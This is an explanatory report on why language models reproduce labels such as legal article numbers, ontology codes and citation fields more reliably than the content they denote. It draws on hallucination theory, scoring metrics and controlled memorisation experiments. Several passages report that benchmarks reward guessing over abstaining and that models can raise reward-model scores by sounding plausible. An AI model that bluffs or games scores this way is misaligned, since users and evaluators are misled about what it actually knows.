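# Why language models recall identifiers and labels better than the content attached to them

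## Labels, their content, and how a model learns both

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often name sources: an article of a law, a scientific paper, a medical code. Sometimes they name the right source but describe its content incorrectly. Suppose a foreigner with permanent residence in China asks a chatbot about taking a job there. The chatbot answers that under Article 48 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, permanent residents must obtain a separate work permit before they start. The law exists and Article 48 governs the matter, but it allows foreigners with permanent residence to live and work in China with just their residence permit. A reader who checked only the article number would not discover the error.

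That exchange is fictional, but *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models know Chinese statutes, records a worse one about the same article. When asked for the text of Article 48, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a paragraph about people stranded in China by natural disasters or equipment failure, which matches nothing in any version of the law.

### Labels and what they stand for

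In this report, a *label* is a short string that names or points to something longer, and the longer thing is its *content*. In the example, "Article 48" is the label and the rule about permanent residents is the content. Headings, titles, authors' names and codes are labels too.

Some labels reveal much of their content. The gene symbol TP53 stands for "tumor protein p53", and anyone who knows how geneticists abbreviate could work out one from the other. TP53 is a *meaningful label*. HP:0001337, the code for tremor in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs of disease, is an *arbitrary code* because its digits give no hint of what it means. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) use both examples in *From memorization to generalization* and point out that a single gene can have both kinds of label, since TP53 is also HGNC:11998 in the official register of human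 gene names. Arbitrary codes don't resemble each other even when their contents do. In the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. As *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) observes, a model can't derive either code from the name, so it has to have memorised them. The article numbers of laws are mostly arbitrary too, with a few exceptions. For instance, Article 1 of a Chinese statute usually states the law's purpose.

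In *Identifiers for the 21st century*, McMurry, Juty and colleagues (2017) advise database builders to use opaque codes, which carry no meaning, because scientists revise their categories and a code that describes nothing cannot go out of date. They also recommend that every database publish a formal pattern for its identifiers, so that software can recognise and validate them. That pattern is the *format*, meaning the length, prefix and punctuation that all labels of a kind share, whether or not a given one is correct. A Human Phenotype Ontology code, for example, is "HP:" followed by seven digits. Software that checks the format will catch a missing digit but will accept seven digits that somebody made up.

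A reference to a scientific paper is a set of labels that includes the title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and usually a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a publication. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, scored seven fields separately: title, first author, co-authors, year, journal, volume and pages. Separate scores are necessary because a reference can have some fields right and others wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of references in computing-education papers, found one whose title, venue and DOI all belonged to a real publication but whose listed authors were prominent people in the field who had not written it. The DOI can also be wrong, and *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for verifying references, has a category for DOIs that are invalid or belong to another work. A citation therefore can't always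 be classed as simply real or fake. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with corrupted fields, and the second kind is partly right. None of these fields is the content of the paper, so a reference can be correct in all seven and still be cited for a finding that the paper does not contain.

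### What training does with both

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

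P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". The formula makes no distinction between an article number and the sentence that follows it. Both are tokens to predict, and no separate record connects them. If a model links "Article 48" to the right rule, this is because that rule was a likely continuation of that label in the training text. Short, frequently repeated strings have an advantage in this process.

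Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, and that writing one word at a time is mostly not the cause. In their analysis, errors are hardest to avoid where the facts have no pattern. Arbitrary codes, like birthdays, can't be inferred from other examples, whereas spelling follows regularities that a model can learn.

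After training, a model no longer has access to its training texts. Unless it is given documents or search results, its parameters are its only memory, a condition Niimi calls a closed system. The model then either reproduces a text word for word from its parameters, which is called *verbatim recall*, or assembles a probable one.

Developers then train the model further on whole answers. Human graders, or a second model that imitates their judgements, score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The effects on accuracy are mixed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback improves truthfulness on several tests, but also that the second model's scores are an imperfect stand-in for truth, so a model can raise its score by sounding plausible. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests developers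 use to measure progress. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so a model that maximises its score will guess however small p is. Specific labels, such as dates and section numbers, are well suited to this kind of guessing.

*Retrieval* gives the model documents or search results to read, so it need not answer from memory. This helps but does not guarantee that label and content match. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, with web search, for Article 82 of China's Securities Law as it stood in August 2014. The model found a page from 1998 and returned that year's Article 82, a provision on takeover bids that had since become Article 89. By 2014, Article 82 banned trading securities with public funds. Even when a model has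 the right text, it may not use it well. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) gave models German public-law exam cases and, in one condition, the text of nearly all the provisions the reference solution cited. Scores rose by only 2 to 6 points out of 100.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that models recall labels better than content can mean at least three things. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

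Recalling labels better than content can mean reproducing them more accurately. The Article 48 example illustrates this meaning, since the chatbot gave both a number and a rule in reply to the same question, and only the number was right. A fair test would put many such questions to a model and compare how often it cites the correct article with how often it states the rule correctly.

The claim can also mean that a model finds a label from its content more easily than it finds the content from the label. A *label-to-content question* gives the label and asks what it stands for. The *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), for example, asks for the content of Article 16 of the law on mediating and arbitrating labour disputes, and forbids paraphrase. A *content-to-label question* shows the model a provision and asks for its number. To compare the two directions, researchers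 need to ask about the same pairs both ways. Pericharla and colleagues did so with 600 phenotype terms. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right code for 8.8% of the terms and the right term for none of the codes. The researchers suggest that word order in the training text is responsible, since writers usually put a term such as "ataxia" before its code, which gives the model practice at predicting codes from terms but little at the reverse. The result supports the claim about direction, but it doesn't show that models are good at recalling labels, since GPT-4o got more than 90% of the codes wrong.

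Finally, it can mean that the model gets the format right even when the label and the content are both wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are well-formed dates, but none is in autumn, when his birthday falls. Niimi got a similar result by asking GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique. The model returned a reference to a paper that does not exist, with authors, year, title, journal, volume and page range all in the right order. Some of the authors' names, the opening of the title and the journal name seem to have come from different real publications.

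*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports the same mixture from a manual inspection of fabricated references. They included real venues attached to titles that never appeared there, surnames from the right research area recombined into new author lists, and DOIs that had valid syntax but led nowhere. Each part of the citation looked right by itself. *GhostCite* (2026) argues that citations are easy to imitate because they follow rigid templates. The template appears in every reference in a model's training data, whereas any particular reference may appear once or never.

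The claim about format is the easiest of the three to establish, because each made-up label in the correct format is an example of it, with no need to compare two scores. The claim about accuracy is much harder to establish because it requires a common measure for a number and a paragraph.

### Why the scores do not line up

A tester can mark a code right or wrong, but must first decide how much of it has to match. When Xu and colleagues required the correct paragraph as well as the correct article, average accuracy fell to roughly a third of its former level. Under either rule, the score is the percentage of correct answers, which is easy to interpret.

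A common measure for text is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is 2L / (m + n), where L is the number of words in that sequence, m the number in the original and n the number in the answer. Suppose the original is this twelve-word version of the Article 48 rule: "Foreigners with permanent residence may work in China on their residence permit." A false answer that copies it but inserts "not" after "may" has thirteen words, twelve of them shared, and scores 24/25, or 0.96. The true answer "A permanent resident needs no separate work permit" shares only "permanent", "work" and "permit", and scores 6/20, or 0.30, so the false answer scores about three times as high.

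BLEU counts short word sequences that the answer shares with the original, so it also gives paraphrases low scores. BERTScore turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its use in context, then compares the lists from the two texts. This gives credit for synonyms, but also for text that is merely on the same subject. A similar measure gave one of Niimi's references 0.798 out of 1, even though the reference's co-authors, journal, volume and pages were fabricated.

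Whether a model seems to recall a legal provision's text better than its article number can depend on how its recitation is scored. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, led both in reciting provisions and in naming the right article. Shown a provision, it gave the right article number 58.8% of the time. Its recitations scored 0.808 by BERTScore, 0.555 by ROUGE-L and 0.451 by BLEU. These scores can't be soundly compared with the 58.8%, because they measure resemblance to the original text rather than the share of correct answers. Such a comparison would favor the text if it used BERTScore and the number if it used BLEU. The tasks also run in opposite directions, one from text to number and the other from number to text, so any difference could reflect the direction of recall. GPT-4o's scores varied more between measures, at 0.592 by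 BERTScore and 0.018 by BLEU, which Xu and colleagues read as a sign that it conveys the gist and rarely the wording.

Pericharla and colleagues used exact matching in both directions, which is stricter on content than on codes. A phenotype has one code but can have several names, so a model that answers with a synonym for the official term gets no credit, even though it has arguably understood the code.

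High scores are easier to interpret than middling ones. Zubaer and colleagues gave 32 models only the identifiers of German provisions, asked for the text, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L on a 100-point scale. On the hundred provisions that appear in the most court decisions, Claude Opus 5 averaged 90, a score that is hard to reach without reproducing the text closely. Mistral Large averaged 51. It could have recited half the provisions perfectly and missed the rest, or paraphrased all of them accurately. The instructions invited a detailed summary when exact recall failed, and ROUGE-L gives a correct summary partial credit at best.

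The remaining option is to judge answers by their meaning, which is what users care about. This requires competent readers, who can disagree. Zubaer and colleagues cite work in which many examiners marked the same law-exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18, and the harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. In their own study, three language models judged the essays, and their average scores for the strongest essay writer differed by as much as 20 points out of 100.

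## Why theory expects short, repeated strings to be recalled first

Tests that compare recall of labels and content are hard to interpret, so it helps to know what result to expect. Labels have four advantages for a model trained to predict the next token: they are short, writers repeat them, they contain little information, and they share a format with thousands of other labels. Some labels lack one or more of these advantages. In theory, a model should recall a short but rare code poorly, for example.

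### Length

Suppose a model is reproducing a text word for word, and gets each token right with probability p if all the earlier ones are right. It then gets a string of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.98, a five-token label is right about 90% of the time and a 200-token passage less than 2% of the time. To get the passage right 90% of the time, the model needs a p of about 0.9995, or one error in roughly 1,900 tokens instead of one in 50.

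| Chance that each token is right | 5 tokens all right | 20 tokens all right | 200 tokens all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | practically 0% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.995 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9995 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Setting p to 0.98 favors the argument because that is close to the value that maximizes the gap in recall between 5-token and 200-token strings. The gap closes as p approaches 1, so a strong model might recite a frequently copied law almost as reliably as it names it.

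The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that p is the same at every position. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this. It starts from a similar calculation, in which a 1% error rate per token leaves a 100-token text fully correct only 37% of the time, and objects that this rate averages over very different tokens. A few key tokens account for most of the risk. Grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest, and their error rate falls towards zero as the context grows. Suppose that a 200-token legal provision has ten key tokens, each with a 2% chance of error, and that the model never gets the others wrong. It then reproduces the provision correctly 82% of the time, not far below the 90% for a label with five key tokens. Accuracy therefore depends on how many tokens are hard to predict, and a long text may have few of them.

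One error can also lead to more, because a model's output becomes part of its input. After one wrong word, the model is continuing a text that differs from the original. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses this problem, known as exposure bias. Exposure bias doesn't change the figures in the table, where a single wrong token counts as failure, but it can lower scores on tests that give partial credit.

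The length argument applies only to verbatim recall. At p = 0.98, a 200-token passage contains four wrong tokens on average if the errors stay isolated, and a reader may still get the gist. But a single wrong digit in an article number points to a different article. Length may therefore be no disadvantage when testers grade content by its meaning.

### Repetition

A label appears wherever people discuss its content, but the full text appears in far fewer places. Suppose 2,000 pages in the training data mention an article of a law by number. Of these, 1,460 only cite it, 500 also paraphrase the rule, and 40 reproduce it in full. The *exposure count*, the number of times something appears in the training data, is then 2,000 for the label, 540 for the gist and 40 for the exact wording. In theory, the model should learn them in that order.

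The imbalance is probably larger for scientific papers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that even uncited papers often appear on their authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several publication indexes. These listings repeat the title and authors but rarely the findings. Developers may increase the imbalance further when they remove duplicates from training data. Deleting extra copies of a statute reduces how often the model sees its wording, but leaves scattered mentions of its article numbers in place.

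Sometimes people repeat the content more often than its label. Many writers quote "To be, or not to be" without adding that it comes from Act 3, Scene 1 of *Hamlet*, so the line probably appears in a model's training data more often than its reference.

Models store more information when they see each fact more often during training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of fact each model had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit with 100 exposures.

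Those models were trained only on useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk, meaning biographies of so many other people that hardly any of them recurred. At 100 exposures, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, capacity was still lower by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. If ordinary web text has the same effect as this junk, it reduces recall of content with few exposures far more than recall of a label with many. Putting the same marker before every useful biography, much as a website's name might precede its pages, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Models might therefore recall the text of a law on a recognisable official site better than its exposure count suggests.

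A language model can retain almost nothing word for word from text that appears only once in its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text after carefully removing duplicates. They gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it continued word for word. When the training set was large enough, the models succeeded about as often on passages they had never seen as on passages from their training data. These successes came from text that was easy to predict without memorization.

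### Information

Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one code from a medical vocabulary of 18,800 takes 14.2 bits. A 200-token passage takes far more. In some experiments, Morris and colleagues used random text whose tokens were drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and 200 tokens would carry 2,200. Real prose is more predictable, but at an assumed 3 bits per token, a 200-token passage still carries 600 bits, about 42 times as many as the code.

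To measure how many bits a model can hold, Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences. These contain no patterns, so the models could predict them only from memory. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li arrived at their figure of 2 bits per parameter by counting only the facts in each biography, about 47.6 bits per person apart from the name, and ignoring the wording around them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

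Researchers disagree somewhat about how storage grows with model size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a given set of random facts, up to 49,920 of them. Counting every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, close to the 2024 estimate. But on the largest dataset, 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. The table grew with the dataset because every invented entity had its own token. The number of other parameters grew much more slowly than the number of facts. They attribute earlier, less favourable results to short training and limited tuning. The experiments did not establish whether the number of other parameters would still grow so slowly with a fixed vocabulary, which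 ordinary language models have.

By these estimates, lack of space can't be the main reason a large model forgets codes. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Identifying all 18,800 codes takes about 267,000 bits, or 0.002% of that capacity. Even storing a 600-bit passage for each code would take less than 0.1%.

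A model has limited space to store everything it learns from its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, if the figure holds for models hundreds of times larger than those they measured, that model has room for about 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot store most of its training text word for word. Training favors whatever improves prediction, and storing a frequent 14-bit label improves prediction more often, and takes less space, than storing a rare 600-bit passage.

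The information argument gives labels an advantage only when their content is long. A medical code may stand for a single term, such as "tremor". Choosing the right term from 18,800 takes the same 14.2 bits as choosing the right code, so neither the code nor the term has an advantage.

### Shared format

A model can learn the format of Human Phenotype Ontology codes from all of them together. If 18,800 codes each appear five times in the training data, the model is exposed to their shared format 94,000 times.

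Allen-Zhu and Li's formula for the information in their biographies makes a similar distinction between what people have in common and what is particular to each. In a simplified form, with N people, K attributes and a pool of D possible values for each attribute, it has these two parts:

Facts about individuals: N × K × log₂ D bits

Pools of possible values: K × D × log₂(Tᴸ / D) bits

Here T is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and L is the length of a value in tokens. The number of people appears only in the first expression. A model has to learn a list of 300 universities only once, however many graduates there are, but it needs about 8 more bits per person to record which one they attended. A format should take even fewer bits to store than the list, because a short rule can describe it.

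Morris and colleagues suggest why a model might retain such patterns when it loses individual items. In their experiments on web text, models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. As the datasets grew beyond that point, memorisation declined and the models got better at predicting new text. They write that this may be because a full model has to share information between passages to save space. Basareh and colleagues also found that models could store facts with a regular structure in less space than random ones, but only after extensive tuning. With the limited tuning common in earlier work, both kinds took the same amount of space.

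A model that has learned little beyond the format will produce well-formed codes that are wrong. "HP:" followed by seven digits allows 10 million possible codes. If 18,800 of them are in use, a model choosing digits at random would produce an existing code about once in 530 attempts, and the correct code once in 10 million. Real models probably do better, since they can also learn which digits are common in each position.

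### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues turned the intuition about rare facts into a theorem. They relate generating statements to a task that is in a sense easier, judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can judge statements if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The test is half true statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate on this test, with corrections that are often small. If nothing in the training data separates a person's true birthday from the other 364 dates, the model can't reliably judge the date, so it can't reliably generate it either.

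The theorem on arbitrary facts takes N training examples and counts the facts that appear in exactly one of them. Dividing that count by N gives the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training distribution. Suppose a corpus contains a billion statements of birthdays, and a fifth of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The two middle terms are then about half a percentage point each, so the model's error rate on birthdays should be at least 19% minus δ.

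The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements in a sample are about something that occurs only once, roughly a fifth of new statements will be about something missing from the sample. A model that imitates the distribution of statements about birthdays will produce birthdays for people it has no information about, and most will be wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

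The theorem applies to well-calibrated models, which pretrained models tend to be. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support both parts of the argument. Invented facts became more common in roughly direct proportion to the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of invention. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the theorem lets us use simple counts of the training data to estimate how often a well-calibrated model will make things up.

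Labels and content can have very different singleton rates. A paper's title may appear on dozens of pages while only one page describes its third experiment. The theorem then gives reason to expect errors in details of the experiment that cannot be inferred from anything else, but not in the title.

Citations are hard for this theory to explain. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version of the theorem, concluded that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, because most publications appear in the training data more than once. Models invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a possible cause. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare references with birthdays and with capital cities, which models rarely get wrong. They suggest that a neural network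 may store titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data. So repetition removes one cause of error but does not guarantee recall.

### Rewards for guessing

A model that has not learned a label could decline to give one, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

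The 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but it would rank below o4-mini on accuracy because it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If the model is told to answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and a guess with a 90% chance of being right scores zero on average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stakes rose. But at stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they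 would have done better by never answering.

Guessing should also raise measured recall of labels more than of content. In a law with 100 articles, a blind guess at an article's number is right 1% of the time. A model that has learned which ten articles deal with the subject can guess right 10% of the time without having learned the number. A blind guess at the wording of a provision is almost never right.

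### When a short label should be hard to recall

The same theory predicts that models recall most arbitrary codes poorly, even though such codes are short, take few bits to identify and follow a strict format. Suppose a model has learned the format and the leading zeros of a phenotype code but has to guess the last four digits. With a one-in-ten chance for each digit, it gets the code right 0.01% of the time. The 200-token passage with p = 0.98 is far longer, but it came out right 1.8% of the time, about 176 times as often, because the model was much more likely to get each token right.

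For most text, a model can raise that chance by using grammar and subject matter to narrow down the next word. Similarly, someone who has forgotten the exact title of a paper can often reconstruct part of it from what the paper is about. Neither grammar nor subject matter helps with the digits of an arbitrary code, which are all key tokens in the sense of *Beyond Exponential Decay*. A model can learn them only from repeated examples of the code together with its meaning.

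Most codes probably aren't repeated much. Codes for common diseases appear in many documents, but a code for a rare sign of disease may appear in little besides the vocabulary's own files and copies of them. Theory therefore predicts that models will recall a few common codes and give well-formed wrong answers for many of the others. GPT-4o's failure on more than 90% of phenotype codes fits this prediction. A model may still be able to explain what a tremor is, since thousands of texts describe tremors without mentioning a code. In such cases the model has learned the content better than the label, but it may be unable to get from the code to the content because the digits don't indicate what the code means.

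Article numbers are easier to recall because picking one of 100 takes only 6.6 bits and lawyers often cite the important ones. Models should therefore recall the numbers of much-discussed articles well and those of rarely cited ones less well.

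## Training experiments that control what the model sees

Theories of recall are hard to test on commercial models because outsiders rarely know how often, or in what wording, a label or its content appeared in the training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing or inventing the training texts themselves, so they know exactly how often each item appeared. However, most of these experiments use small models, and many use fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, instead of pretraining.

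### Reciting a passage from its label

In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT2-large, a 774-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, to memorise 440 passages, each with a label. For 400 passages, the training data also contained requests to recite the passage from its label. The other 40 appeared only as text to memorise, and they tested whether the model could recite these from their labels too. The passages were either Wikipedia paragraphs or random letters and digits with the same number of tokens. The labels were Wikipedia titles, numbers such as #123, or three rare tokens picked at random. The model went through the data 100 times.

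| Passage | Label: title | Label: number | Label: rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraph, recited exactly | 85.0% | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| Wikipedia paragraph, BLEU | 96.2 | 96.7 | 73.4 |
| Random characters, recited exactly | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Random characters, BLEU | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

An arbitrary number worked about as well as a meaningful title. The gap was four of the 40 test passages, which may be due to chance. The experiment also shows that a small model can recite whole paragraphs if it sees a small number of them often enough. It can't show whether labels are easier to recall than content, because every question included the label.

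*Cite Pretrain* (2025) tested the opposite direction by putting the label after the document, so that the model would learn to produce the label from the content. In preliminary experiments, titles led to better memorisation than numbers. A label's meaning may matter more when a model has to write the label than when it only has to respond to one, since the content helps predict a title but not a number.

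Zhu and colleagues then asked GPT2-large for single sentences. Given a passage's title, it recited the first sentence exactly 97.5% of the time, the second 5.0% and the last 0.0%. With the passage in its prompt, the model scored 95.0% on the second sentence and 87.5% on the last, so confusion about the words "second" and "last" can't explain the failures. When it recited the whole passage from memory before giving the sentence, it scored 87.5% on the second and 85.0% on the last. The model had stored the later sentences in its parameters but had to recite the passage from the beginning to retrieve them.

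Questions about the passages produced a similar result. GPT2-large answered 24.3% of questions exactly when given the correct number as a label, 23.3% with a wrong number, and 22.0% with no label. The model could recite a passage from its number, but the number barely helped it answer questions about the passage. Reciting the passage first raised the score to 57.7%, compared with 73.7% when the passage was in the prompt. Titles helped a little even without recitation. The model answered 26.7% of questions with the right title and 20.7% with a wrong one, probably because a title hints at the answer.

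Zhu and colleagues repeated these experiments on two larger models, Qwen1.5-4B and Llama2-7B. When they were asked for numbered sentences from passages they knew by title, the models got 22.5% and 17.0% exactly right, compared with 34.5% for GPT2-large. Reciting the passage first raised their scores to 100% and 95.5%. A newer model that reasons in writing before it answers could recite the passage without being told to, so it may have less of this problem.

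If the same thing happens with statutes, a model could connect an article number to the article's opening and still fail to recall an exception in the third sentence. A reader who checked only the number and first line against the original would not notice the error.

### One, two and three exposures

Most text appears far fewer than a hundred times in pretraining. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, studied what models retain after seeing text one to three times. The study mainly used 600 sentences from blog posts published too late to be in the models' training data, but also included sequences of random words and strings of scrambled characters. The 19 models had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters.

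In the recognition test, a model passed if it gave a studied sentence a higher probability than a new one. In the recall test, it received the first half of a studied sentence and had to complete it. For the retention test, Orhan continued training GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, on news articles after three exposures to the studied sentences.

| Test | Ordinary sentences | Random words and random strings |
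|---|---|---|
| Recognition, 1 exposure | Very high | Very high |
| Recall, 1 exposure | Far from perfect | Far from perfect |
| Recall, 2 exposures | Very high in the best models | Near chance |
| Recall, 3 exposures | Near perfect in most models | High in the best models |
| Recall after about 10 further training updates | Much lower, but above chance | At chance |
| Recall after 100,000 further updates | Still above chance | At chance |

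Models recognised studied sentences after one exposure, even when the alternative differed by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". A model that can't write the code for tremor might therefore still pick it out of a list, and a multiple-choice test could make its memory for codes look much better than an open question would.

Orhan tested recall immediately after exposure and chose training settings that maximised it, whereas in pretraining many thousands of updates may follow exposure. The retention test shows that even ten updates can make a large difference to recall. These different conditions may explain why the recall results seem to conflict with the finding of Morris and colleagues that models retain almost nothing word for word from text they see once.

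Random strings took more exposures to memorize than sentences and were forgotten faster, which agrees with the prediction that arbitrary codes are hard to recall. But Orhan's strings were as long as sentences, while a phenotype code has only seven digits and may be easier to recall because it is shorter. Among the ordinary sentences, those that one 7-billion-parameter model recalled perfectly after a single exposure were shorter on average than the rest.

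Orhan repeated the experiments on a copy of GPT-J-6B trained from scratch on only 143 million tokens and got similar results, so the pattern doesn't require a fully pretrained model. The study did not include models above 13 billion parameters or models trained to follow instructions.

### Memorised facts that questions can't reach

A model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in a 2023 paper. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies, repeating each one 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half.

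When given a training biography up to a fact, the model predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. Such facts are *encoded*, meaning that the model can complete them when given the kind of text it learned them from. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It answered 33% correctly for birth dates, which always came immediately after the name, and these account for more than half of the 9.7% average.

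Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. Just before the employer's name, the classifiers could identify the employer almost every time, but one fact earlier they succeeded only about 2% of the time. The model had apparently learned to infer the employer from the birth date, university and other preceding facts, and had not linked the employer to the person's name. A question that contained only the name therefore didn't give it enough information to identify the employer.

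Changing the training text solved the problem:

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One version, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Shuffling puts different facts directly after the name, so the model has to predict them from the name alone. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect when they added versions of their passages that moved each sentence to the front in turn. Recall of individual sentences rose from 34.5% to 100%, whereas adding the same number of identical copies lowered it to 23.5%.

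In these experiments, the person's name is the label and the biography is the content. The official text of a law resembles the single fixed biography, because every copy has the same wording. A model that has seen only such copies may be able to recite an article but not answer a question about it. Commentaries and news reports put well-known laws in other words, but an obscure provision may appear only in its official wording.

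Two other results from Allen-Zhu and Li make this less worrying for real models. Training on several versions of some people's biographies also improved answers about people with only one biography, so a model trained on many paraphrased laws might do better on the obscure ones. And when the researchers mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though the training data had only one biography of each person.

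The original failure persisted in a model with 682 million parameters that saw each biography 1,350 times. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with 1 billion parameters and 20 million people, and cite another team that confirmed the finding on Llama-7B. All of these models are small by current standards.

### Which comes first, the label or the content

In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the name always came before the facts, however much the rest varied. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested what happens when a question reverses the order of the training text. They invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 facts the name came first in training, and for another 30 the description did. A third set appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that facts can be reversed. The researchers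 wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on all of them, and then asked about the facts in new wordings.

| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% (gives the description) | 0.0% (gives the name) |
| Description, then name | 96.7% (gives the name) | 0.1% (gives the description) |

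GPT-3 did not give the correct name a higher probability than a random one in the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues suggest that learning "A is B" changes how the model represents A, because the model uses A to predict B. That step does not train it to predict A from B. The problem lies in recalling facts from training, since models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

In the same-direction tests, GPT-3 recalled names almost twice as often as descriptions after training on equal numbers of paraphrases. Of all the experiments in this section, this comes closest to comparing labels and content at the same exposure count. Berglund and colleagues caution that part of the gap comes from exact-match scoring, because a name is easier to match exactly than a description. The names and descriptions also came from two different sets of facts.

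The reversal failure was the same in a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 and in Llama-7B, and it persisted with a dataset of 40,000 documents. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but identified the child only 33% of the time when given a parent it had named. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

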